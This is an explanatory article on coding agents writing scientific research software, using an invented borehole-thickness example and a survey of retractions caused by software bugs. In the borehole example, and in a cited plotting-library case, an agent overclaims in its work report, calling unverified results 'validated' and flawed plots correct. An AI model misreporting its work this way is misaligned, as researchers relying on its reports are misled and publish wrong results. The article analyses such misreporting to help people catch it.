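# Coding Agents and Silent Errors in Scientific Research Software

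## Why wrong scientific code is hard to notice

Research software is code that produces, processes or analyses data for a scientific result. It ranges from a short script that averages a column of measurements to a climate model of several hundred thousand lines. *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software* (Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2022) defines it to include scripts, algorithms, workflows and executables created during research or for a research purpose. The definition excludes an operating system that a laboratory only uses.

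Researchers have begun to use coding agents to write and test this code and to translate it between programming languages. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and revises its work over many steps with little supervision. When it finishes, it returns a work report, its own account of what it changed, ran and checked. Some work reports are false. In ordinary software, a false report often comes to light quickly because the feature the agent claimed to have fixed still visibly fails. Errors in scientific code can be harder to notice because the code may run normally and give plausible but wrong results. Such a fault is called a silent error, and neither the person who delegated the work nor the people who later read the paper can easily see it.

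### Who writes research software, and how they test it

Scientists write much of this code themselves. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 earlier studies, reports that the programs demand so much specialist knowledge that a scientist either writes them or works closely with the person who does. Some universities and laboratories employ research software engineers to build and maintain such code, but people trained in other fields still do much of the programming. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) notes that scientists report too little training in software development and too little incentive to get more.

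Thin testing has understandable causes. Scientists often write code to explore an idea, so they discover what the program should do as they go, as O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) point out in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. Many programs start as a prototype for a single paper. *Do Research Software Engineers and Software Engineering Researchers Speak the Same Language?* (2025) describes developers whose only tests are a few sample inputs and outputs, and who would find the full range of professional test types excessive for short-lived code. But in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues observe that some prototypes become infrastructure on which a whole field depends, even though funding and careers reward new results over upkeep.

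Scientists also tend to treat the code and the scientific model inside it as one thing, Kanewala and Bieman found in their review. They run the program to test the model, and when the output looks odd, they suspect the model rather than the code. The review mentions scientists who believed they had to change the physics or invent a new algorithm, and who later traced the problem to a small fault in the code. A fault that produces normal-looking output is worse, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

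### One delegated task, from request to report

Take an invented but ordinary task. A geologist has records from 40 vertical boreholes, all of which pass through the same tilted bed of rock. A vertical hole crosses a tilted bed at a slant, so the drilled length overstates the bed's thickness. The correction is school trigonometry:

true thickness = drilled length × cos(dip)

Dip is the angle between the bed and the horizontal, which is 25 degrees at every borehole. The geologist asks a coding agent to add this correction to the group's analysis script, test it and redraw the summary figure.

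The agent opens the script and the data file, writes a new function and runs the script. The script stops with an error because a column name in the code doesn't match the data file. The agent corrects the name and reruns the script, which now finishes. The agent then writes three tests. The first checks that a flat bed, with a dip of zero, keeps its full drilled length. The second checks that the true thickness never exceeds the drilled length. The third checks that doubling the drilled length doubles the thickness. All three pass. The agent redraws the figure and writes in its final message: "Added dip correction for all 40 boreholes. All tests pass. Results validated against the borehole data."

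That message is the work report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that such reports matter because people who hand off a task come back to the report and do not follow each step, and an agent that resumes the job in a later session also depends on the records of earlier work. The paper divides a report into claims, or statements that somebody can check. The geologist's report contains three. The first describes a real edit. The second is true, but it rests on self-written tests, meaning that the agent wrote both the tests and the code they check. The third is an overclaim, a statement that the agent's own record of actions contradicts. The record shows that the agent read the borehole data as input and never compared the results with anything.

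### A crash and a silent error

The new function is wrong. The data file gives the dip in degrees, but Python's cosine function takes radians (a full circle is 360 degrees, or about 6.28 radians). The agent passed in 25 without converting it. For a hole that passes through 20.0 metres of the bed, the two calculations give the following results.

| | Cosine | Thickness of the bed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 25 degrees | 0.906 | 18.1 m |
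| As coded: 25 radians | 0.991 | 19.8 m |

Twenty-five radians is almost exactly four full turns, so its cosine is close to 1 and the code makes hardly any correction. The calculated bed thickness is about 9% too large. The result of 19.8 metres looks plausible because it is slightly less than the drilled length, as it should be. The same factor multiplies all 40 values, so the figure still shows the correct relative pattern across the boreholes. If the dip had been 60 degrees, the same line of code would have returned about minus 19 metres, an obvious error.

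The column name mistake, by contrast, caused a crash. The program stopped, the error message pointed to the problem, and the agent repaired it at once. Agents can run code and read error messages, so they are best placed to remove faults that cause crashes. The faults that remain are in code that runs. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a case study of agents in astrophysics, calls these "silent wrong computation". Confusing degrees with radians is a familiar example. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system whose builders tested its checks by planting defects, including this confusion, a flipped sign and histogram bins shifted by half a bin. Li and colleagues add altered numerical defaults and cases that a program skips without notice.

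Yang and colleagues describe a false report about ordinary software. A user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server, saw the same errors and challenged the agent, which then found the fault. The geologist, by contrast, will never see an error message that contradicts the agent's report.

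### The test oracle problem

Every test needs a source for the right answer, which software engineers call the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. To judge whether the function is right to return "false" for 1900, the tester must know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The right answer is just as easy to find for a web form, because whoever ordered the form can say that it must refuse an e-mail address without an @ sign. But a researcher simulates how a pollutant will spread through an unexplored aquifer because nobody knows the answer, so it is hard to find a reliable way to judge whether the output is correct. This difficulty is called the oracle problem.

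Kanewala and Bieman give several reasons why this problem is so serious in science. The answer may be unknown in advance, or known only approximately. The output may be too complex to work out by hand, and an uncertain model may have no single correct output. Even with a good expected value, the tester has to choose a tolerance, because rounding can make two correct programs give slightly different results. A wide tolerance lets real faults through. If the geologist had accepted anything within 10% of the right thickness, because field measurements vary by about that much, the radian error would have passed the test.

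Testers work around the problem with partial oracles. They check a property that any correct output must have, check a relation between two runs, or compare the program with reference code, an established implementation of the same calculation. These checks help only to the extent that they distinguish correct output from incorrect output. The agent's three tests could not, because the cosine of zero is 1 in both degrees and radians, no cosine exceeds 1 in either unit, and doubling the input doubles the output whatever factor multiplies it. A coverage figure, which measures how much of the code the tests execute, would not have revealed the error either. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) warns that such figures tend to take no account of the input values, and here a single test on a flat bed executes the whole formula.

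The geologist's script does not suffer from the oracle problem. Any textbook confirms that a dip of 60 degrees must halve the drilled length, and one test with that value would have exposed the error. A weak test is easier to fix than a missing oracle, but the message "all tests pass" looks the same in both cases.

Mughal and Bilal therefore ask where an oracle gets its authority, meaning what one could cite to defend its verdict. They rank a source that is independent of the code above one derived from it. Suppose the agent had run its own function, obtained 19.8 metres and stored that as the expected value. The test would catch any later change to the function, but not the fault already in it. This is a shared error, a mistake present in both the code and the check on it. Tests that an agent writes for its own code are prone to shared errors because the misunderstanding that shaped the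 code can also shape the test.

### Verification and validation

The work report uses the word "validated", which means something different from "verified". Verification is checking that code correctly carries out the intended computation, while validation is checking that the computation describes the real system. In the borehole case, verification means checking that the script multiplies the drilled length by the cosine of 25 degrees. Validation means checking that this formula suits the hillside. The holes must be vertical and the bed must be a flat sheet, because even correct code gives a wrong thickness if the bed folds between boreholes.

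For simulations, the National Research Council further divides verification into code verification, which establishes whether the program implements the intended algorithm, and solution verification, which estimates how accurately that algorithm solves the equations for the quantity of interest. A program can do well on solution verification while solving the wrong equations. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of a diffusion problem, each differing from the researcher's request in one way. All five run to completion and produce a plausible field. When a solver converges, it has solved some system of equations, but someone still has to check that it was the intended one.

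Code can also match its source and still give wrong results. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that implemented a published model of how a material traps tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The publication had left out a term for the tritium that escapes as heat treatment removes defects from the material. The agent copied the omission, so the program overestimated the trapped tritium, and a line-by-line comparison with the publication would not have revealed the error.

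Validated code still needs verification, because real-world data are often too coarse to expose a coding fault. If the geologist also measures the bed in a cliff face and gets 19 metres, give or take 1.5, then 18.1 and 19.8 are both consistent with that measurement. Kanewala and Bieman note that scientific communities define "validation" and "verification" inconsistently, and programmers commonly call a file "validated" when it merely has the right columns. When an agent describes its work as validated, it is therefore useful to ask what it compared with what.

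### From a work report to a published paper

Suppose the geologist accepts the report. The figure goes into a manuscript, 19.8 metres goes into the abstract, and the methods section states that the group validated its thickness calculation. With each restatement, the claim loses detail but sounds just as confident. Three weak tests became "all tests pass", then "validated", then a statement under the names of several scientists. The methods section also prints the correct formula, so a referee who checks the formula will approve it.

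Referees seldom get further than that. In BioMed Central's *Peer Review Week 2023* (2023), one reviewer says they usually look at the core of the algorithm but can't go through the code line by line, and another respondent doubts that editors can always find someone competent in both the science and the programming. Some journals now require authors to share their code. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *How Does Mandated Code Sharing Change Peer Review?* (2023), an editor at *PLOS Computational Biology* describes reviewers who judge whether a submission includes enough code to reproduce the results. The borehole script would pass that check because it is complete.

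A few papers have their code rerun through CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person runs the code on the paper's data and issues a certificate. *CODECHECK*, a journal article about the scheme, says that this is rare in ordinary peer review, where referees already have too much to do. In a talk also titled *CODECHECK*, Eglen and Nüst (2026) explain that the checker confirms that the code runs and produces the expected number of output files but does not assess whether the code is valid, so the geologist's script would receive a certificate.

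Each common safeguard, then, acts on a particular step, and a fault that has passed that step can travel on.

| Step | Safeguard that acts on it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the code | A specification that fixes units and formulas; review by a person or by a second model | A mistake in the specification, or one that the reviewer shares |
| The code passes its tests | Tests with answers from outside the code; reference code; continuous integration, which reruns the tests at every change | Weak tests, which continuous integration repeats as readily as strong ones |
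| The agent reports its work | Comparison of each claim with the record of commands and outputs | A true claim about a test that proves little |
| A number enters a figure or manuscript | Provenance, the recorded path from the number back to its run, code version and data | A wrong number with a complete record |
| Referees assess the paper | Code-sharing rules; an independent rerun | Any fault that gives the same result twice |
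| Others cite the result or reuse the code | Replication with separately written code; correction or retraction | Work that relied on the result before the correction |

Papers were retracted over software faults before coding agents existed, and O'Brien notes that a single wrong line can invalidate a conclusion. If another group adopts the borehole script as reference code, its wrong output becomes the expected answer in tests of the next program. A correct program will then fail its test because it gives 18.1 metres where the reference gives 19.8.

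## What software errors have done to published papers

When a published paper is retracted, or formally withdrawn, because of a software fault, the retraction notice and articles about it often record who found the fault, how they found it and what it was. How each fault was found deserves the most attention, because some of the methods would work just as well on code written by an agent and others would not.

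### A rival structure

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers that gave the wrong shapes for MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial transporter proteins of a kind involved in drug resistance.

The group used X-ray crystallography, which reconstructs a molecule from the pattern of spots that a crystal produces in an X-ray beam. The spots come in pairs, labelled (h, k, l) and (−h, −k, −l). Heavy atoms soaked into the crystal make the two spots of a pair slightly unequal. The difference between their amplitudes helps to settle which of two mirror-image pictures of the molecule is the right one:

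Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|

Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that a home-made conversion program swapped the two members of each pair. This reversed the sign of every difference between them, and the resulting map was a mirror image of the true one.

The usual quality statistics looked normal because they depend on the size of Δ and not on its sign. Jeffrey flipped the sign in sound data from two other proteins, processed both versions with standard software, and got almost indistinguishable statistics for the correct and flipped data. At high resolution a crystallographer would still notice the problem, because the natural building blocks of proteins don't fit a mirrored map. But the first MsbA data had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms, which makes it very hard to see which way a helix turns.

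The one warning was a high free R factor, which measures how badly a model fits data held back from the fitting. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the figure by about seven percentage points. Kanewala and Bieman describe the same habit of suspecting the science before the code. Jeffrey thinks the group should have caught the error when it compared its model with the map, and suspects that it cared more about reaching a publishable free R factor. The later papers repeated the mistake, partly because the first structure influenced how the group interpreted each new map.

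Some colleagues had doubts from the start. In *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Gawrylewski quotes Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London, who "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a sharper structure of a related transporter that conflicted with Chang's. Chang then traced the fault to the program. On 22 December 2006, five years after the first paper, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) withdrew the three *Science* papers in *Retraction*, and retractions of the other two followed. By then, other researchers had cited the five papers 729 times.

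The group never made the program public, so outsiders can test the group's explanation only by imitating the program, as Jeffrey did. The error reproduced in that test accounts for the mirrored map but not fully for the published structures, which also joined parts of the protein chain in the wrong order.

### A replication and a journal club

In 2015 the sociologists Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham reported that a marriage was more likely to end in divorce when the wife fell seriously ill, but not when the husband did. The retraction notice, which the news site Retraction Watch printed in full in *To our horror* (2015), cites a major error in the coding of marital status. According to the South African news site IOL, the analysis had counted people who left the study as divorced.

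That mistake produces no odd-looking value, because "divorced" is a legitimate entry for marital status and long surveys always lose participants. The finding also came with a ready explanation. The University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Karraker finds divorce after age 50 more common when wives fall ill* (2014) had publicised the finding 14 months before the retraction, along with Karraker's suggestion that social expectations make it harder for men to care for a sick spouse.

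Researchers at Bowling Green State University found the error when they tried to replicate the result. The authors told the editor and retracted the paper in July 2015. The journal published a corrected version that September. Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015) reports that the gender difference remained only for heart disease.

Barry Hall's error lasted only about three months. Hall studied phylogenetic trees, the branching diagrams that show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. Programs that build these trees give each group, or clade, a confidence value. In *Measures of Clade Confidence Do Not Correlate with Accuracy of Phylogenetic Trees*, Hall and Salipante (2007) used simulated data, for which they knew the true tree, to test whether high confidence meant that a clade was real. They found no relation between confidence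 and accuracy, and called the result surprising.

Sarah Otto of the University of British Columbia planned to discuss the paper at a journal club. Flores recounts in *PLoS journal retracts phylogenetics paper* that Otto noticed that an example tree in a figure didn't match a table of results for the same gene. She asked for the trees for that gene, compared them with the true ones by hand and found a strong correlation. Hall searched his software, found a bug he had introduced late in its development, and asked the journal to retract the paper, whose conclusion he called "completely wrong".

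The simulation in Hall's study supplied the right answers, so the study didn't have the oracle problem. But the program that should have used those answers was faulty, and nobody had checked even a few trees by eye.

### Authors who went back to their own analysis

Sarah Darby's group at the University of Oxford compared evidence on radiotherapy for breast cancer from randomised trials with evidence from a large US cancer registry. From 1990 the registry recorded extra details about each patient, and the group wanted to adjust for them. One line of code set those details to "unknown" for most of the women, which left little data for the adjustment. The retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Error in one line of code sinks cancer study*, shows how much the results changed for women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes and who had a mastectomy. In the notice, a ratio above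 1 means that more of the irradiated women died.

| Death rate, irradiated compared with not irradiated | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from breast cancer | 1.32 | 0.89 |
| Deaths from all causes | 1.18 | 0.85 |

An apparent harm became an apparent benefit. The wrong figure of 1.32 had a confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.36, which looks very precise. But such an interval accounts for chance variation in the data, not for coding errors.

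The authors found the error themselves during further analyses. Darby asked the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* whether it preferred a correction or a retraction. The journal chose to retract the paper in 2016, the year it was published, and ran the new results as correspondence. The paper's main conclusion, that registry data can mislead about the effects of treatment, still held.

In February 2016, *eLife* published a paper by Geoffrey Goodhill's group at the University of Queensland on how growing nerve fibres find their way. The group retracted it a little over two years later, after trying to reproduce its own analysis, because it could no longer support the numbers. According to the notice by Nguyen, Dayan and colleagues, *Retraction*, the first author could not supply the source data for the control experiments behind five figures, or the final version of the code that drew them. The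 spreadsheets published with the figures were also wrong. The University of Queensland's *Researchers withdraw 2016 article* (2018) mentions errors in the computer code, but readers can't learn what they were because the final version is missing. The group found no problem with the mathematical model.

Other retraction notices describe equally ordinary faults. Monica Bertoia and colleagues withdrew a 2012 paper on blood pressure guidelines because a medication file had several rows per person, and merging it with the other files had inflated the sample from 10,198 people to 24,989. Two papers based on a trial of cholesterol treatment were retracted because somebody ran the anonymisation script twice. The first run had passed its quality checks, but the second replaced the correct identifiers with random ones.

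Most of these errors occurred in data preparation, where a script converts, merges or recodes a file before the analysis begins. Chang's program converted one file format to another, and Karraker and Latham recoded a variable, as did Darby's group. Readers and referees give these steps little scrutiny, and it is tempting to hand them to a coding agent.

### The same script on another computer

Chemists often identify a new compound by comparing its measured nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals with the signals computed for a candidate structure. Many collected the computed values from a folder of files using the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, a set of Python scripts published in 2014. The scripts worked correctly only if the operating system listed the files in sorted order. Windows did, but Linux and macOS might not, and the scripts could then combine numbers that didn't belong together.

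In a 2019 *Organic Letters* paper on compounds from a cyanobacterium, Jayanti Bhandari Neupane and colleagues described a software fault that produced different chemical shifts from the same files on different computers. The fault had gone unnoticed for five years because a chemist who always works on one machine gets the same answer every time, which makes the answer look correct. News coverage said that the fault might have affected hundreds of studies. That figure describes possible exposure, since a study run on a computer that sorted the files would not have been affected.

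### A 15-year-old bug and a larger problem

The best-known dispute over a software fault concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity in many thousands of small volumes called voxels. With so many voxels, some appear active by chance. A common remedy, cluster inference, keeps every voxel that passes a threshold such as p = 0.01, then accepts only groups of neighbouring voxels that are larger than chance would produce. 3dClustSim, a function in the AFNI software package, uses simulation to estimate how large a chance cluster can be. A bug made it search an image that was too small, so it underestimated how often large clusters arise by chance, and users accepted too many clusters.

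Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson found the bug while testing AFNI against two other packages. They compared randomly chosen groups of healthy people scanned at rest, which should show no difference. A sound method gives a false positive in 5% of such comparisons. AFNI's false positive rate was particularly high under some settings, so they examined how 3dClustSim worked. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015) reported that the bug was 15 years old and that the AFNI group had fixed it in May 2015. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson wrote in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017) that they could never have found the bug if AFNI had not been open source.

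Fixing the bug made only a modest difference. In one example, false positives fell from 11.5% to 8.6% at a threshold of p = 0.001, and from 31.0% to 27.1% at the looser threshold of p = 0.01, still more than five times the intended 5%. Most of the excess came from two wrong assumptions in the statistical model: that the similarity between neighbouring voxels is the same everywhere in the brain, and that it fades faster with distance than it does in real scans. Verification could have caught the bug, but these assumptions would have caused errors even in correct code, so finding them required validating the model against real scans.

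AFNI's maintainers objected to how the story had spread. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, repeated the simulations and estimated that the bug had raised the false positive rate by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points at the looser threshold and 1 to 2 at the stricter one. They pointed out that the headline 70% false positive rate had not come from AFNI, and called the original conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". Eklund and his co-authors agreed that the bug was minor and that quoting the highest observed rate was too pessimistic, but they stood by their criticism of the statistical assumptions.

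The number of papers affected also shrank. The 2016 article in the journal *PNAS* had mentioned 40,000 fMRI studies, and newspapers took this as the number in doubt. Nichols regretted the figure within weeks. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) he started from the whole literature and multiplied by the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple testing, the share of those that used cluster inference, and the share of those that used the problematic threshold:

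40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,580

*PNAS* initially declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed to. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI publications had used the problematic setting.

Both estimates count papers that used a weak statistical threshold in any package, not papers affected by the bug or papers with false findings. Nichols took his last factor from a sample of 480 studies, of which only 57 used AFNI. A counted paper may report a real effect that would survive reanalysis, a real effect that would lose its significance, or a false effect. Eklund and his co-authors doubt that anyone will ever sort most of the papers into these groups, because so few researchers archived their data. They advise readers to distrust results that only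 just passed the threshold.

### Gene names that became dates

Some software errors damage papers without leading to a retraction. For years, Microsoft Excel's default settings converted certain gene names to dates, such as SEPT1 to 1 September and MARCH1 to 1 March. Barry Zeeberg and colleagues described the problem in 2004. In 2016, Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta scanned papers in leading genomics journals and found converted names in about a fifth of those with gene lists in Excel files.

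When Excel converts gene names to dates, the error is easy to miss because a few dates don't stand out in a list of several thousand genes. It usually doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, but anyone who later searches the list for SEPT1 won't find it. In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed the affected genes, so SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 is now MARCHF1. Microsoft released an update in 2023 that lets users prevent the conversion.

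### Why faults that fit expectations last longer

Russell Poldrack's laboratory at Stanford University posted a preprint criticising how the ABCD Study, a large study of child development, ran a test of self-control. The laboratory's script for converting the raw data files had selected the wrong trials and gave a wrong value for a basic measure of behaviour. The ABCD team found the error in the laboratory's shared code. In *Coding error postmortem*, Poldrack, Hagen and Bissett (2020) explain that they had been in a hurry and that their own reviewer had read the main analysis script but not the conversion script. They add that the error had pushed the value in the direction they expected. They use the term "bug-hacking" for the tendency to find bugs mainly when the output contradicts the hypothesis.

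*Error detection bias in research*, an essay from an online forum, explains this reasoning at more length. A researcher might expect a relative risk of about 1.5 and not be very surprised by anything from 0.9 to 2.0. The researcher will search carefully for bugs if the estimate falls outside that range, but will check only casually if it falls inside. The worst case is when the true value lies outside the range and a bug moves the estimate inside it, because nobody then looks for the bug that is hiding a discovery.

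Checking surprising results more carefully than expected ones can strongly bias which errors survive. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 analyses each contain a fault, and that 50 give expected results and 50 give surprising ones. If researchers find 80% of the faults behind surprising results but only 20% of those behind expected ones, 40 faulty analyses with expected results remain, but only 10 with surprising ones. Four-fifths of the remaining errors then support what people already believed, although the original faults favoured neither side.

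The evidence for this bias comes mostly from people who noticed it in themselves, and two of the retractions are evidence against it. Hall and Salipante published a result that surprised even them. Chang's structures conflicted with biochemical data from the beginning, yet the group published four more papers. A surprising result can also be exciting, which gives researchers a reason to stop checking, so how carefully they check seems to depend on whether anyone wants the result to be wrong.

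Particle physicists have a partial remedy called blinding, which keeps them from ending the search for errors just because a result agrees with theory. In the discussion under the essay, one physicist describes adding a hidden random number to every result while the code was under development. The number stayed the same from run to run, so people could still see sudden changes in the output but couldn't tell whether a value agreed with theory. A review committee had to approve removing the number. The physicist still found a sign error in the code later, because of a question at the thesis defence.

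An agent can acquire the same bias from its instructions. If a researcher tells it that the answer should be about 1.5, it may stop revising once it gets a result close to that.

### Why retractions undercount errors

Nobody knows how many published results depend on faulty code. Poldrack and colleagues cite a study of professional teams that found between 1.05 and 7.5 defects per 1,000 lines, and other estimates of 15 to 50. They see no reason to expect better from scientists with little training. Even at the lowest rate, a 5,000-line analysis would contain about five defects, though many would not affect a published number. The forum essay's guess is that coding errors affect at least 20% of published studies, and one commenter's guess is above 80% for studies with more than 500 lines of custom code.

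Retractions are far rarer. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports more than 10,000 in 2023, a record driven up by problems other than software errors, and notes that observers believe even this is a small part of the problem. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 12,651 retracted papers, whose notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% and a paper mill or manipulated peer review for 22%. Software faults account for an unknown part of that 27%, which also includes contaminated samples and bad arithmetic.

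In *Retracted articles use less free and open-source software and cite it worse*, Schindler, Yan and colleagues (2023) analysed the software mentioned in 1,924 retraction notices and 3,271 retracted articles, and compared the articles with others matched by year, field and journal rank. Some notices listed software errors or misuse as a reason for retraction. The retracted articles used less free and open-source software than the matched articles, and less often followed the guidelines for citing it.

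The study doesn't establish that closed software causes retractions. Authors who fabricate data or buy papers from paper mills may also name different tools from other authors, and matching by year, field and journal can't remove that difference. The method also depends on authors reporting their software, and they can easily leave an unnamed home-made script out of a methods section. Chang's program and Darby's single line were both home-made. Because the study starts from retracted papers, it can't show how many faulty papers remain in print.

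Retraction counts can miss software faults for several reasons. Someone has to find the fault first, which is difficult when the authors keep the code private or have lost it. The authors may then respond without retracting the paper. Poldrack's group uploaded a revised preprint and told the journal's editor. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff left five countries out of a spreadsheet average in a widely cited paper on public debt. They acknowledged the error in a newspaper column and maintained their conclusion. The outcome also depends on the editor's preference, and another journal might have corrected Darby's paper instead of retracting it.

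Searching correction and retraction notices for "coding error" is an unreliable way to find software errors. In the social sciences, "coding" often means assigning labels to data, so the phrase may refer to a bug, a mislabelled column or a research assistant's mistake. The search also misses software errors described only as "errors in the analysis".

### Which of these discoveries an agent would not have prevented

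None of the cases above is a retraction or correction from 2025 or 2026, and nobody has traced any of the faults to code written by a language model. Retraction Watch's summaries of ten retractions over coding errors, including that of a 2023 paper on long COVID in children, don't mention such a fault either. This is weak evidence that agents are safe, because several of the human errors took years to surface and researchers have only recently begun delegating whole analyses to agents. A notice may also leave out who wrote the code. The Oxford notice prints the corrected figures but could have read the same if an agent had made the mistake. Readers know that a doctoral student made it only because Darby told a journalist.

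The routes by which people found the old faults differ in how well they would work on agent-written code.

| What exposed the fault | Case | How long it stood | If an agent had written the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with another group's result | Chang's proteins | 5 years | Works as before |
| Independent replication | Divorce study | Some months in print | Works if the second analysis is truly separate |
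| A colleague who read or reused the work | Hall's trees; Poldrack's preprint | About 3 months for Hall | Works if the paper shares its data or code |
| The authors' own further analysis | Oxford study; *eLife* paper | Under a year; 2 years | Weaker if the agent reuses its own code |
| A run on another machine | Willoughby–Hoye scripts | 5 years | Works only for faults that depend on the machine |
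| A test on data with a known answer | 3dClustSim | 15 years | Works as before |

Conflict with other results is the most robust of these, because Locher's crystal structure did not depend on Chang's software. It is also slow and requires a second group with a reason to measure the same thing, and few people will ever drill the geologist's 40 boreholes again.

Replication can miss an error when both teams use the same model. The Bowling Green researchers' analysis differed from the original because they prepared the marital status variable themselves. If both teams had given the same survey files to the same model, it might have treated the missing participants the same way twice, and the two analyses would have agreed on a wrong result. Rerunning the code on other computers catches a narrower range of errors. It would expose an agent's careless assumption about file order, but not the geologist's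 confusion of degrees and radians, which gives 19.8 metres on every computer.

Coding agents would probably most weaken the check that happens when researchers return to their own analysis. Darby's group caught its mistake while doing more work on the same data. A researcher who asks an agent to do that work may never open the original file, and the agent is likely to import the existing function. The second paper would then repeat the error and agree with the first.

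Otto's method would still work almost unchanged. She compared, by hand, a figure that showed a real tree with a table that summarised many of them, without needing to read any of Hall's code.

Faulty results can keep circulating after a paper is retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that 53% of a random sample of 400 retracted papers were cited a year or more after their retraction. It also estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains 48% of the retracted papers in health and biology. For 79% of the retracted papers checked, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. A model trained on that text can learn a withdrawn result, or the method behind it, with no sign that anything was wrong.

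## Deciding which research code to give to an agent

Whether to give research code to an agent depends less on the code's length than on the consequences of an error and whether the code can be checked independently. A ten-line merging script is not necessarily safer to hand over than a whole statistical package. In the Oxford radiotherapy study, one wrong line turned an apparent benefit into an apparent harm.

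The consequences of an error depend on who will use the output and how soon someone would notice the error. A mislabelled axis on a slide for a group meeting takes a minute to fix, while a wrong default in a shared package can affect the work of people who have never met the package's author.

The check must be independent of the agent, and wrong code must fail it. The geologist had such a check, a test with a dip of 60 degrees, but never used it. A strong check can justify delegating even code whose errors would be serious, because the group can find those errors before anyone relies on the result. Without a strong check, delegation makes sense only where mistakes would do little harm.

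Checking also takes time. *Do AI coding agents save scientists time?* (R-bloggers, 2026), by an ecosystem modeller, argues that there is little point in using agents for models that a scientist has to understand, because the scientist must still study the code.

### Four tasks

Suppose a group wants to port a 20-year-old Fortran program to Python. Every later paper from the group will depend on the new version, so an error would be serious. Porting is still a good task to give to an agent, because the old program provides the expected answer for any input, and the group can compare the two versions on thousands of inputs. But the new program will reproduce any bug in the old one, and the two may still differ on inputs that nobody tried.

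A mistake in a plotting script usually does little harm, and the script is easy to check. The R-bloggers author often has agents write code for unusual figures and doesn't need to understand the code, because the figure shows whether it is right. A person has to check the figure, though. Li and colleagues include an account by James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute, who used an agent to expand a plotting library called kuva. The agent would declare a plot correct when its labels overlapped or an element was upside down, so people now inspect more than 900 test plots by eye before a release. Visual inspection checks only the drawing, and the geologist's figure looked fine even though every thickness was 9% too large. A plotting script is therefore safe to delegate if it only draws numbers that other, checked code has calculated. If it also filters or averages the data, the group is delegating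 part of the analysis.

A new estimator, meaning a new method for calculating an unknown quantity from data, has no older program to match, and a paper's main conclusion may rest on it. The usual check is to simulate data from a known true value and see whether the method recovers it. Doing this well takes statistical skill. Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho, two of the field report's contributors, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, an R package for Bayesian statistics, and then had agents add sampling methods that the original lacks. These samplers explore the plausible values of each parameter in steps, and should take larger steps where the plausible range is wider. The agent's code inverted the scale:

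needed: variance of the parameter; coded: 1 / variance of the parameter

The new samplers passed their first test despite the error because all the parameters in that model had ranges of about the same width, which let another part of the sampler compensate. In a second model, one parameter's range was about nine times wider than the others, and the samplers failed to converge.

Comparing average estimates missed another fault, in how one sampler built its path, but simulation-based calibration exposed it. This procedure draws a true value, simulates data from it, runs the sampler on those data and records where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws. Over hundreds of repetitions, every rank should occur about equally often, but here the ranks were skewed toward one end. Anyone who stopped at comparing averages would have released a biased estimator. A group can reasonably delegate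 a new estimator to an agent if it can run and interpret simulation-based calibration.

Cleaning raw data is the hardest of the four tasks to check. There is usually no earlier output to match and no formula with a known answer, and many of the choices are scientific, such as how to code a participant who leaves a study. In the retracted divorce paper, the wrong choice on that question produced the headline finding. Partial checks can still catch some errors. Counting people before and after each merge would have exposed the inflated sample in the blood pressure paper. A researcher can also clean 50 records by hand, including unusual ones, before the agent sees the file. This way the researcher makes the difficult decisions personally, and can then check that the agent's script reproduces those 50 records.

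### The case for delegation

For much research software, if an agent doesn't do the work, realistically nobody will. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published R scripts, 74% of which failed on their first run in a clean environment. In another study, 57% of 98 tools for analysing biological data failed when researchers followed the tools' own installation instructions. The July 2026 field report describes eight projects that tackled this kind of neglect or made slow programs faster.

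| Project | What changed | Who set the acceptance target | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
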